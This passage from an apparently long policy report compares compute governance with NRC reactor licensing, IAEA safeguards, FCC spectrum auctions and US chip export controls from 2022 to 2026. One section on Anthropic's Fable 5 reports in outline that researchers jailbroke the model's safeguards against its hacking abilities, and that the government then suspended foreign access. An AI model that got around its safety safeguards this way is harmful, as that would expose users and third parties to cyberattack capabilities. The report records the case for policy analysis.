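Congress tried to speed up the NRC in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the agency to license more efficiently. The act set a 25-month target for licensing repeat designs at existing nuclear sites. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on any new reactor, less than half the time Vogtle took, and limits the fees it can collect if it runs late. The order also gave the agency 18 months, ending in November 2026, to rewrite its regulations.

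By the order's first anniversary the NRC had completed five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026). It had also renewed one power station's operating licence in under a year. In July it issued a 553-page proposal, which Patel (2026) describes in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In October it issued a rule on disputed applications. Hearings used to wait until the staff had finished their technical review, but they will now start as soon as the NRC accepts that there is a genuine issue to argue. Most cases should take about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Overlapping the two stages saves time without lowering the safety standard, and a compute regulator could do the same.

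Other changes remove checks, such as a November rule that restricts the ACRS to safety-significant issues, especially "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the rule, but outside reviewers are useful partly because they notice problems that the regulator considers routine. In the 1960s, the ACRS was the first to warn that molten fuel could burn through a reactor's containment building, which the AEC had treated as the last line of defence.

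Another NRC rule, from October 2026, lets companies rely on earlier approvals of their designs by the Energy Department or the Pentagon. The NRC still grants the licence. But the Energy Department inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, so this rule partly reverses the split that Congress made in 1974.

The White House has also gained more control over the commissioners. Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, in June 2025 and gave no cause, although the law required one, as it did for the FTC's commissioners. *Slaughter* almost certainly removes that protection too, because the NRC does the same kinds of work as the FTC. A separate order from February 2025 requires independent agencies to send their important rules to the White House for review.

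These changes would alter a case like Tarapur. Carter couldn't dismiss the commissioners who refused to license the fuel export, so he had to overrule them openly, and that gave Congress a vote. A president today could replace enough commissioners to get the licence approved, and Congress would get no vote. A compute statute that copied the 1978 procedure would therefore need to send the most important exports to Congress whether or not the commission approved them.

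### How the inspectors came to exist

International control of nuclear material took much longer to build than any American agency. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should own the most dangerous nuclear facilities, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. Ireland began pressing for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima.

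The NPT recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, which checks the declarations. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

An inspection works like an audit. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480. It should have 120 left. Inspectors compare the plant's records with those of its suppliers and customers, weigh containers and take samples for analysis. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. If they find 117 kilograms, the difference may be due to theft or measurement error, and the agency has to work out which.

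The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. A large plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel may handle 8,000 kilograms a year, so if its measurements are off by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. For that reason, inspectors watch how such plants operate as well as checking their plutonium accounts.

The accounts also omit whatever a government never declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional protocol that gives it more information and wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

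North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off inspections until 1992. Within months, samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactors in exchange for fuel oil and two new power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

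Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration with their first samples, but the response failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, and the Security Council, where China has a veto, didn't impose sanctions until after North Korea's nuclear test. Even so, North Korea is the only country to have left the treaty, which has been in force for more than 50 years.

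### Plutonium and chips

Inspectors would find chips easier to count than plutonium, because each chip is a separate object with a serial number and counting them involves no measurement error that could conceal a theft. They also wouldn't need to check every chip. If 100 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre were missing, a random check of 300 places would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If only ten were missing, inspectors would have to check about 2,600 places to have the same chance. But ten chips can't train a frontier model, so a compute inspectorate could ignore losses that small, provided they didn't add up across many sites. The IAEA can't ignore small losses of plutonium, because eight kilograms is enough to destroy a city.

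Inspectors can learn less about past use by counting chips than by examining spent nuclear fuel, which carries measurable physical evidence of what a reactor has been doing. A chip used for three months on a forbidden training run looks the same afterwards as one used to answer customers' questions.

Suppliers also keep less leverage over chips than over reactors. India's Tarapur plant needed new fuel regularly, so Washington could refuse each new delivery, but a chip the customer owns needs no refuelling.

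The analogy is weakest on time. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and a licensed reactor may run for 60 or more, so a four-year review is a small part of either. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every two years. A review as long as Vogtle's would last almost two generations, and even Trump's 18-month limit would use up most of one. By then the buyer would want a different chip, so delay alone could have the effect of an export ban without a vote. But a smuggled chip loses most of its importance within several years, so one early failure of control does less lasting damage than a theft of plutonium.

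The same turnover affects compute thresholds. The IAEA has used its eight-kilogram figure for plutonium for decades because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. Governments took more than a decade to agree on the NPT and would be badly placed to keep revising a compute threshold.

Nuclear licensing is a better model for large data centres than for chip exports. A data centre's building, power supply and security may last 15 or 20 years, while the operator replaces the chips several times. A commission could spend a year reviewing the site and the operator, much as the NRC reviews a reactor's site separately from its design. The operator could then change chips freely within an agreed limit on total computing power.

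## The record of radio spectrum allocation

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that carry broadcasts, phone calls, radar and satellite signals. Like frontier compute, it is a scarce input that a company needs before it can offer a service. A phone company that wins a band of frequencies then spends years building a network around it. Several companies often want the same frequencies, so officials must choose among them, which the NRC seldom has to do with reactors. Spectrum is therefore the most useful of the three precedents for deciding who should get scarce chips first.

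### Who controls the airwaves

Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934 to manage spectrum for everyone outside the federal government. The FCC decides what each band of frequencies is for (allocation) and then who gets a licence to use it in a given area (assignment). Five commissioners vote on the main decisions, and since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss them at will.

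The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an office in the Commerce Department, manages the frequencies that federal agencies use. It also represents those agencies when an FCC decision would affect them. This happens often, because federal and private users share more than 90% of American spectrum. Congress decides whether the FCC may auction licences, and has always granted that power for a limited time.

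The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, handles signals that cross borders. Its members revise a treaty called the Radio Regulations at a conference every three or four years. Few treaty bodies update technical limits so regularly, but the updates can still come late. In 2019 the FCC auctioned frequencies near 24 gigahertz (GHz) for 5G phone networks, although NASA and the US weather agency warned that the signals could disturb satellite measurements of water vapour. The ITU conference adopted stricter limits later that year, and the FCC was still evaluating them in 2021, according to SpaceNews. A compute threshold would need much faster revision. To keep pace with efficiency gains as Epoch AI estimates them, it would have to fall 64-fold between conferences four years apart.

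Neither the FCC nor NTIA can overrule the other. In 2005 GAO warned that neither had the final say over spectrum and that this made reform harder. In 2021 GAO found that the agencies still had no clear process for when they couldn't agree.

### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

For most of its first 50 years, the FCC held a comparative hearing when several companies wanted the same licence. Each applicant argued that it would serve the public best, and officials compared them against criteria published in advance. The economist Paul Milgrom called the process "hardly objective", in a passage quoted in Penn State's *FCC Spectrum Auction Data*. It was also slow. Hearings for mobile phone licences in the 30 largest markets took more than two years, according to a 1997 Congressional Budget Office study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore, *Where Do We Go From Here?*

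Congress authorised lotteries for spectrum licences in 1981. Because a free licence could be worth tens of millions of dollars, 30 licences in mid-sized markets drew more than 5,000 applications. Some winners never meant to run a network and sold their licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026). The companies that would use the frequencies sometimes had to wait years to buy them.

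The FCC held its first auction in July 1994. Bids for ten paging licences passed $100 million within minutes and finished at $617 million. In its larger auctions, the FCC kept bidding open on every licence until nobody raised a bid on any of them. A company could therefore assemble licences for neighbouring areas, and switch to others if prices rose too far.

| Method | Main period | Average time from application to licence | Public revenue |
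|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearings | 1934–84 | 720 days | None from the award |
| Lotteries | 1984–93 | 412 days | None from the award |
| Auctions | From 1994 | 233 days | $23 billion bid in the first 14 auctions |

The averages come from the FCC, which was asking Congress for more powers at the time (Gregson, *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*). GAO later found a similar gap, with auctions taking less than a year and hearings more than 18 months. But the figures count only from when companies apply, so they leave out the time the FCC spends deciding which frequencies to sell and writing the rules. Experts consulted by GAO named slow allocation more often than any other weakness of the system, and auctions don't speed it up.

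Auctions were cheap to run, costing the FCC $49 million from 1994 to 1996, about a fifth of one percent of the winning bids. Bazelon and colleagues found no reliable figure for what hearings had cost the government. Companies saved money too. FCC economists Kwerel and Strack (2001) explain in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* that an applicant in a hearing improves its chances by paying lawyers and lobbyists, while a bidder does so by offering more to the Treasury.

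Spectrum auctions have raised less than the winning bids suggested. In one auction the FCC accepted only small businesses and let them pay over ten years at low interest. They bid $10.2 billion, and some defaulted almost at once. The biggest winner, NextWave, went bankrupt, and in 2003 the Supreme Court held that the FCC could not cancel its licences for missed payments. Kwerel and Strack reported that 32 auctions had raised over $32 billion by February 2001, but GAO counted only $14.5 billion from 59 auctions by late 2005. The difference is probably mainly due to the FCC's 2001 resale of NextWave's licences for about $17 billion, which the courts undid.

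BIS's case-by-case review of H200 exports resembles a comparative hearing more than an auction, except that the companies make their case in private. If the government wanted to ration a fixed number of export licences, it could auction them, unless a court treated the proceeds as an unconstitutional export tax.

### Ligado and the Pentagon

Ligado held licences for satellite phone service on frequencies next to those used by GPS and wanted to add a network of ground transmitters. In 2011 the FCC conditionally approved a plan by Ligado's predecessor, LightSquared, and NTIA objected that the transmitters would overload GPS receivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Interference Issues*. Ligado later accepted a buffer of unused frequencies and cut its planned transmission power by 99.3%, according to CSIS's *What the FCC Ligado Approval Means for U.S. Military Systems*.

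In April 2020 the Defense and Transportation Departments said that they and nearly a dozen other agencies were "strongly opposed" to Ligado's 5G plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ligado Wins Approval for Airwaves Plan U.S. Military Opposes* (2020). Aviation Week's *Ligado Networks' Drive To 5G Threatens GPS After FCC Ruling* reports that NTIA told the FCC it was "unable to recommend" approval. But the executive branch was divided, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the FCC to approve the plan quickly. All five commissioners voted for it, on conditions that included coordination with the Pentagon.

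Congress then intervened through the annual defence bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Senate committee's version would have barred the Pentagon from spending money to comply with the FCC's order until it had estimated the cost of the interference. The final law, from January 2021, made Ligado's service depend even more on the Pentagon's decisions.

Congress also asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study the dispute. Their committee concluded that most ordinary GPS receivers, including those in phones and certified aircraft, would be fine. High-precision receivers, which surveyors and farmers use, were the most vulnerable. Satellite phones on the Iridium network could suffer interference up to 732 metres from a Ligado device.

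The committee's account of the testing helps explain why the experts disagreed. Under one method, a new signal is harmful if it lowers a receiver's ratio of signal to noise by one decibel, or about a fifth, whether or not the user would notice. The other method measures how far the signal shifts the receiver's reported position, so the result depends on which receivers the testers choose and how people use them. The committee judged neither method adequate. The Pentagon said its tests showed unacceptable harm to military missions, but it didn't publish the data. Commerce and the Pentagon could have the same argument about chips if one judged them by rated performance and the other by what a military could do with them.

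Ligado never launched its ground network, and in 2023 it sued the government for taking its property. It now claims $50 billion in damages (Neenan, 2026, *Ligado Now Claiming $50 Billion in Damages By Defense Department*). In March 2026 a federal appeals court declined to decide whether an FCC licence can be property that other agencies must respect (Taranto, 2026, *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States*). In October the Justice Department asked the trial court to dismiss the case, arguing that a licence can't be such property (Neenan, 2026, *DOJ Asks Judge to Toss Ligado Takings Case*).

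The FCC had legal authority, technical staff and a unanimous vote, but the Pentagon still got its way because Ligado couldn't meet the licence's conditions without the Pentagon's cooperation. A compute commission could easily end up in the same position. Congress could reduce the risk by stating in the statute whose view prevails and setting a date after which an agency's silence counts as consent.

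### 5G near airports

In early 2021 the FCC auctioned frequencies from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz for 5G, raising a record $81 billion. Aircraft radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground and matter most during landing, use 4.2 to 4.4 GHz. The two bands are 0.22 GHz apart, but some older altimeters can pick up signals from far outside their own band. Their makers had paid less attention to spectrum limits because the neighbouring frequencies were quiet, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Communication Breakdown*.

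AT&T and Verizon planned to start service on December 5, 2021. About a month earlier, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a bulletin about possible interference and asked for data on altimeters. The companies postponed the launch to January 5. The FAA then warned that it would have to ground planes around the country, and the companies agreed to delay again and modify the rollout, according to ITIF's *Filling Gaps in US Spectrum Allocation* (2023).

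The two sides disagree about who was at fault. The Federalist Society's *Will the FAA's Interference Create a No 5G Zone?* accuses the FAA of intervening at the last minute, after the FCC had spent years evaluating the risk. The FAA had already raised the issue in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Spectrum Policy*. The FAA's head also wrote to NTIA on December 1, 2020, shortly before the auction. NTIA summarily dismissed the concerns, according to TeleFrieden, a blog on telecoms policy. But the FAA had not written to the FCC during the public comment period in 2018, which made its warnings easier to overlook. Both agencies seem to deserve some blame.

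The FAA mostly lacked information. Next TV's *Lawmakers Lay Into Agencies, Telecoms Over C-Band Aviation Interference Issues* reports that the agency's head, Steve Dickson, told a House hearing that phone companies had never before had to give the government the data it needed. By then the FAA had cleared 90% of altimeters, and most of the rest were on smaller, older aircraft. A compute regulator should collect safety data before a company pays for chips or starts building, because both sides have much more to lose afterwards.

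The FAA had no power over the phone companies' licences, and the FCC couldn't stop the FAA from grounding aircraft. Neither agency could have imposed a deal alone, so the dispute ended in a voluntary one with the companies.

### Twenty-eight months without auctions

Congress gave the FCC auction power until September 1998 and extended it repeatedly. The last long extension ended in September 2022. Four short ones followed, two of them lasting a week each. When the fourth ran out on March 9, 2023, the FCC lost its general power to hold auctions for the first time in 30 years. Congress restored it on July 4, 2025.

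Members of both parties supported an extension, but they disagreed about what to attach to it. Some bills would have spent the proceeds on emergency-call systems or on removing Chinese equipment from phone networks. Others would have ordered studies or auctions of frequencies that the military uses. Seven bills and an amendment failed across two Congresses, including three bills that would only have extended the power for a few months.

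The lapse also kept some earlier auction winners from getting their licences. The FCC had completed an auction of 2.5 GHz licences but hadn't issued them all, and it read the statute as forbidding it to issue the rest. Congress had to pass a special act to let it do so. Companies could still buy licences from one another, so the lapse favoured those that already held spectrum.

Expected revenue ended the deadlock over the FCC's power to auction spectrum. The Congressional Budget Office expected new auctions to raise more than $85 billion over ten years, and Congress restored the power in a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The power lasts until September 2034, and the FCC can still issue licences after it expires. Congress left out two bands that the bill's supporters did not want to fight over. Progress since then has been slow. NTIA must find 500 megahertz of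 federal spectrum to release, and the first band it named is five megahertz wide, according to Hogan Lovells' *America's New Commercial Spectrum Pipeline Part 1*.

The FCC's experience shows how badly an expiry date on a delegated power can work out, even when the power is popular and raises money. A power to restrict chip exports would have rich opponents and raise no money, so it would be more likely to lapse. When the FCC's power expired, nobody could get new frequencies from the government, whereas if BIS's power to restrict exports expired, anyone could buy chips. An expiry date should therefore apply to permission to export chips, like the 150-day limit on import surcharges, and not to the power to restrict them.

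### Weak rights that last

A spectrum licence gives its holder weak legal protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court wrote that under the Communications Act "no person is to have anything in the nature of a property right" from a licence. In the Ligado case, the trial court held that Congress can restrict a licence, or effectively end it, without paying compensation.

Licences usually run for ten or 15 years, and in practice a company that has built its network and served its customers can expect renewal. Kwerel and Strack note that the FCC may use auctions only for initial licences, so a holder doesn't have to outbid rivals to renew. Companies are unlikely to have paid $81 billion for licences they expected to lose. The expectation of renewal gives much less protection to a newcomer such as Ligado, which had no customers on its ground network when the Pentagon objected.

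The same stability makes outdated uses hard to remove. A study cited by GAO found that only 13% of the spectrum between 30 megahertz and 2.9 GHz was in use at any point over four days in New York City. Congress has had to set up a fund to pay federal agencies for moving to other frequencies. Unlicensed devices are even harder to move, and GAO gives the example of trying to stop people from using their garage-door openers. Chips that a company has sold outright pose much the same problem.

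Congress can decide how long compute licences last and when holders are entitled to renewal, whichever institution issues them. A ten-year data centre licence, renewable for operators who follow the rules, would probably be enough to attract investors, but the regulator should be able to update its technical limits as chips change.

### Interference and danger

The comparison with spectrum is weakest on the purpose of regulation. Governments regulate spectrum mainly to stop users' signals from interfering with one another, as the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* (2025) explains. The victim of interference usually notices it and complains, and turning off the transmitter ends the problem. A compute regulator can't wait for complaints, because a dangerous AI model could harm people who have never heard of its developer, and shutting down the cluster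 that trained it wouldn't delete the model.

The altimeter dispute most resembles the problem of governing compute, because the people at risk were passengers with no part in the contest for frequencies. The FCC's usual process also failed to settle a safety question before the auction.

Auctions are riskier for chips than for spectrum. If the rules already prevent interference, the government can let the highest bidder win, since that company probably expects to serve the most customers. With chips, the highest bidder might be a foreign military or a developer that skimps on safety. Proposals in Congress to give American buyers first call on chips assume that it matters who the buyer is, and an auction ignores that unless the government screens the bidders first.

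The ITU's success is weak evidence that a compute treaty would work, because countries have a selfish reason to follow the rules on frequencies near their borders. A country that ignores them gets interference on its own radios. Secretly exceeding a limit on training compute might instead give a country an advantage over those that kept to it, and the others would need inspectors to find out.

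## Executive control of AI chips and models, 2022 to 2026

Sanctions, reactors and radio licences offer only indirect evidence of how an institution would handle frontier compute. The US executive branch has handled it since 2022, mostly through BIS, and has made and reversed enough decisions for outsiders to measure how long they last. No legislature or treaty body has a comparable record on compute, so some of the problems below may be ones any institution would face in handling it.

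### How BIS makes a rule and grants a licence

Staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) draft a chip rule and circulate it to the departments of State, Defense and Energy. If the rule is significant, the White House budget office also reviews it. BIS then publishes it in the Federal Register, and it can take effect the same day because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual comment period.

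BIS doesn't have to explain its rules in much detail. For the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, it estimated that the 100 extra licence applications a year would take exporters 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes each. Each application has nine certification requirements. BIS published no estimate of how many chips China would buy.

Under an executive order from 1995, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nine days to pass an export licence application to the Defense, State and Energy departments, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, a committee discusses the case and its chair, a Commerce official, decides. The Pentagon can't veto a chip sale, but it or any other department that objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to the cabinet secretaries and finally to the president. The process should end within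 90 days, not counting time BIS spends waiting for the applicant to answer questions.

BIS can restrict an export without first issuing a public rule by sending a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that a named export now needs a licence. The letter is private and takes effect at once. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Nvidia received one about its A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, six weeks before the first public chip rule.

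### Three rules that tightened control

The rule of October 7, 2022 required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. BIS said it would presume against granting one. About a month later Nvidia announced the A800, a version of the A100 with connections slow enough that the rule didn't cover it.

BIS took 11 months to respond. On October 17, 2023, it dropped the test on connections and began judging chips by total processing performance and performance per unit of chip area. It gave companies 30 days to comply, but six days later it told Nvidia that the new limits applied to it immediately.

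Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's TPP but more memory bandwidth than the H100. Memory bandwidth matters most when a finished model is answering users, so the H20 was well suited to running models, though weak for training them. BIS did not restrict it until April 2025. The executive was slow to close both gaps, counting from when each became visible.

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office. Buyers in 18 close allies could import advanced chips freely, while BIS would refuse exports to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with larger amounts for approved data centre operators. The rule also extended export controls to model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough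 computing power run a copy.

Companies had until May 15 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation. The administration promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed only possibilities, from a stricter worldwide licensing system to controls aimed at chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. The government would not enforce the old rule in the meantime, and a company planning a data centre in Malaysia had to guess what would replace it.

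### How long decisions last

On April 9, 2025, the government wrote to Nvidia that H20 sales to China needed a licence. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. On July 14 it announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. The following month Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales to China, an arrangement that is hard to reconcile with the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

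President Trump went further on December 8 and announced that he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), presents the January rule as following from that announcement. The president had therefore decided to allow the sales before BIS set the conditions.

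The 25% charge is an import duty, although it is aimed at exports. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that Trump imposed it by proclamation on January 14, on chips with similar but not identical specifications to those in the BIS rule. BIS reviews applications case by case only for chips that an American laboratory has tested and that ship from the United States. A chip made in Taiwan must therefore enter the country, and incur the duty, on its way to China.

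As a result, BIS can consider on its merits an application to supply a Chinese company with H200s in Shanghai, but it still presumes refusal if the same company wants them for its data centre in Malaysia.

The table counts the days between a decision and the announcement or order that reversed it.

| Decision | Taken | Reversed | Days | Who reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption against selling China chips of the H200's class | October 7, 2022 | December 8, 2025 | 1,158 | Trump, reversing Biden |
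| AI Diffusion Rule | January 15, 2025 | May 13, 2025 | 118 | Trump, reversing Biden |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | April 9, 2025 | July 14, 2025 | 96 | Trump, reversing himself |
| 50% ownership test for restricted companies | September 29, 2025 | November 10, 2025 | 42 | Trump, reversing himself |
| Licence requirement for Anthropic's models | June 12, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | 18 | Trump, reversing himself |

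The median time between a decision and its reversal is 96 days. The intervals get shorter down the table partly because a decision from June 2026 can't yet have lasted three years before its reversal. The table also leaves out decisions that nobody has reversed. China has been unable to buy Nvidia's best chips legally since October 2022, more than four years.

Three of the five reversals happened within one administration. Theories of delegation deal mainly with the risk that the next president will reverse a policy, and party-balanced commissions or statutes with fixed expiry dates are supposed to protect policy from elections. Here the larger source of instability was a single president who treated chip controls as something to trade. The H20 and the ownership test both became part of wider bargaining with Beijing.

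### Selling to China to keep it dependent

The best-known case for flexible control comes from David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser when it changed course. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) summarises his theory that Chinese companies will build AI with or without American chips. Selling them American chips earns the United States revenue and lets it keep some leverage, he argues, whereas cutting them off sends their money to Huawei and Cambricon, which use it to catch up. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the January rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued more generally that controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

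The first part of Sacks's argument depends on whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that China's central bottleneck is its inability to make advanced chips at scale. If Chinese factories can already sell everything they produce, imports give China more computing power without taking customers from Huawei. Khawam reports that the 50% cap would still allow China nearly 900,000 H200 equivalents, roughly twice what its own factories were expected to make in 2026. That would roughly triple China's total supply. At peak speed, 900,000 H200s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 31 hours.

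The cap may be looser than it sounds. The exporter reports its American shipments of the chip when it applies, and that number seems to include past sales. If so, a chip that American companies bought in huge numbers would have a large quota in China even as those companies replace it.

Critics also doubt that anyone can enforce the conditions. The exporter must certify that its Chinese customer will screen remote users and block prohibited ones. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that such certifications face "significant verification challenges". Buyers can move chips after they reach China, and the most likely buyers have documented ties to its military. The Pentagon lists Tencent, for example, as a Chinese military company.

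BIS can check some of the certifications easily, because a laboratory in the United States can measure a chip's speed and Nvidia's accounts record its American sales. But the Pentagon cares most about who uses the chips, and BIS can inspect a site in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that no policy of selling AI chips to China can be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, and that the United States should sell none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, responding to a different complaint, has told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed terms.

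Chinese officials' resistance to Nvidia's chips complicated both sides' arguments. After Washington unblocked the H20 in July 2025, the officials told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns. In December they told technology companies to pause their H200 orders. They later gave some companies conditional approval, reportedly on the understanding that they would also buy Chinese chips. By January Sacks himself was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a note in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. McGuire thinks the refusals were almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips.

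A requirement to buy Chinese chips alongside American ones protects Huawei's sales, which Sacks wanted to prevent. Washington's reversals also made his plan harder, because leverage over China requires it to depend on American chips, and Chinese officials had just watched Washington ban a chip and allow it again within 96 days. Wei Shaojun of China's semiconductor industry association told state media that the country would import chips in order to "catch up better", which he would have had less reason to say if China planned on permanent access. But the critics' fears also depend on China buying the chips, and a ban by Beijing would limit China's computing power as effectively as one by Washington.

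### Eighteen days without Fable

The government first used chip law against an AI model in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with safeguards to stop people from using its hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way around those safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Amazon took its concerns to the government through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) points out that Bessent doesn't directly oversee AI testing.

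An administration official told Axios that the government turned to export controls after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the headline of Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. Bloomberg later reported that the letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

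Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood the jailbreak to be a request for Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

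Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, gave a very different account (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. The official who spoke to Axios also said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Outsiders couldn't tell which of these reasons mattered most, because the government had published neither the letter nor its evidence.

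Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day, a person close to the company told Reuters in a report carried by the Miami Herald. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models but kept the right to reimpose the controls. In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release future ones, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

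A dispute over one jailbreak ended with commitments about models that Anthropic hadn't built yet. The executive acted within three days of the release, faster than in any other decision in this record, and backed down in less than three weeks. That speed was valuable if the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks believed, but if Anthropic was right, hundreds of millions of people lost a product because of a misunderstanding that one meeting between technical staff from both sides might have cleared up.

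Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). If Anthropic had applied for an ordinary export licence, State, Defense and Energy would have had 30 days to comment. BIS can therefore skip the procedure that involves the most experts when it most wants to move fast.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

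Lutnick gave two legal grounds in the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. One was a provision of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a BIS regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign spies. But the firm found no precedent for applying those grounds to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

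A harder question is whether someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country, but the rule applies only to a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives no such release, because the weights, architecture and source code all stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the BIS website.

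The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which involves sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* counters that export rules for ordinary software don't treat sharing the version that runs on a computer with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

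Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and some of Fable's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might qualify. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the fact in dispute.

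On June 23 a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew it a week later, which left little for the court to do. BIS can therefore use the same theory again without a judge having approved it. Few companies will be eager to test it, since they can lose weeks of sales before a court strikes down an order.

### What BIS has to work with

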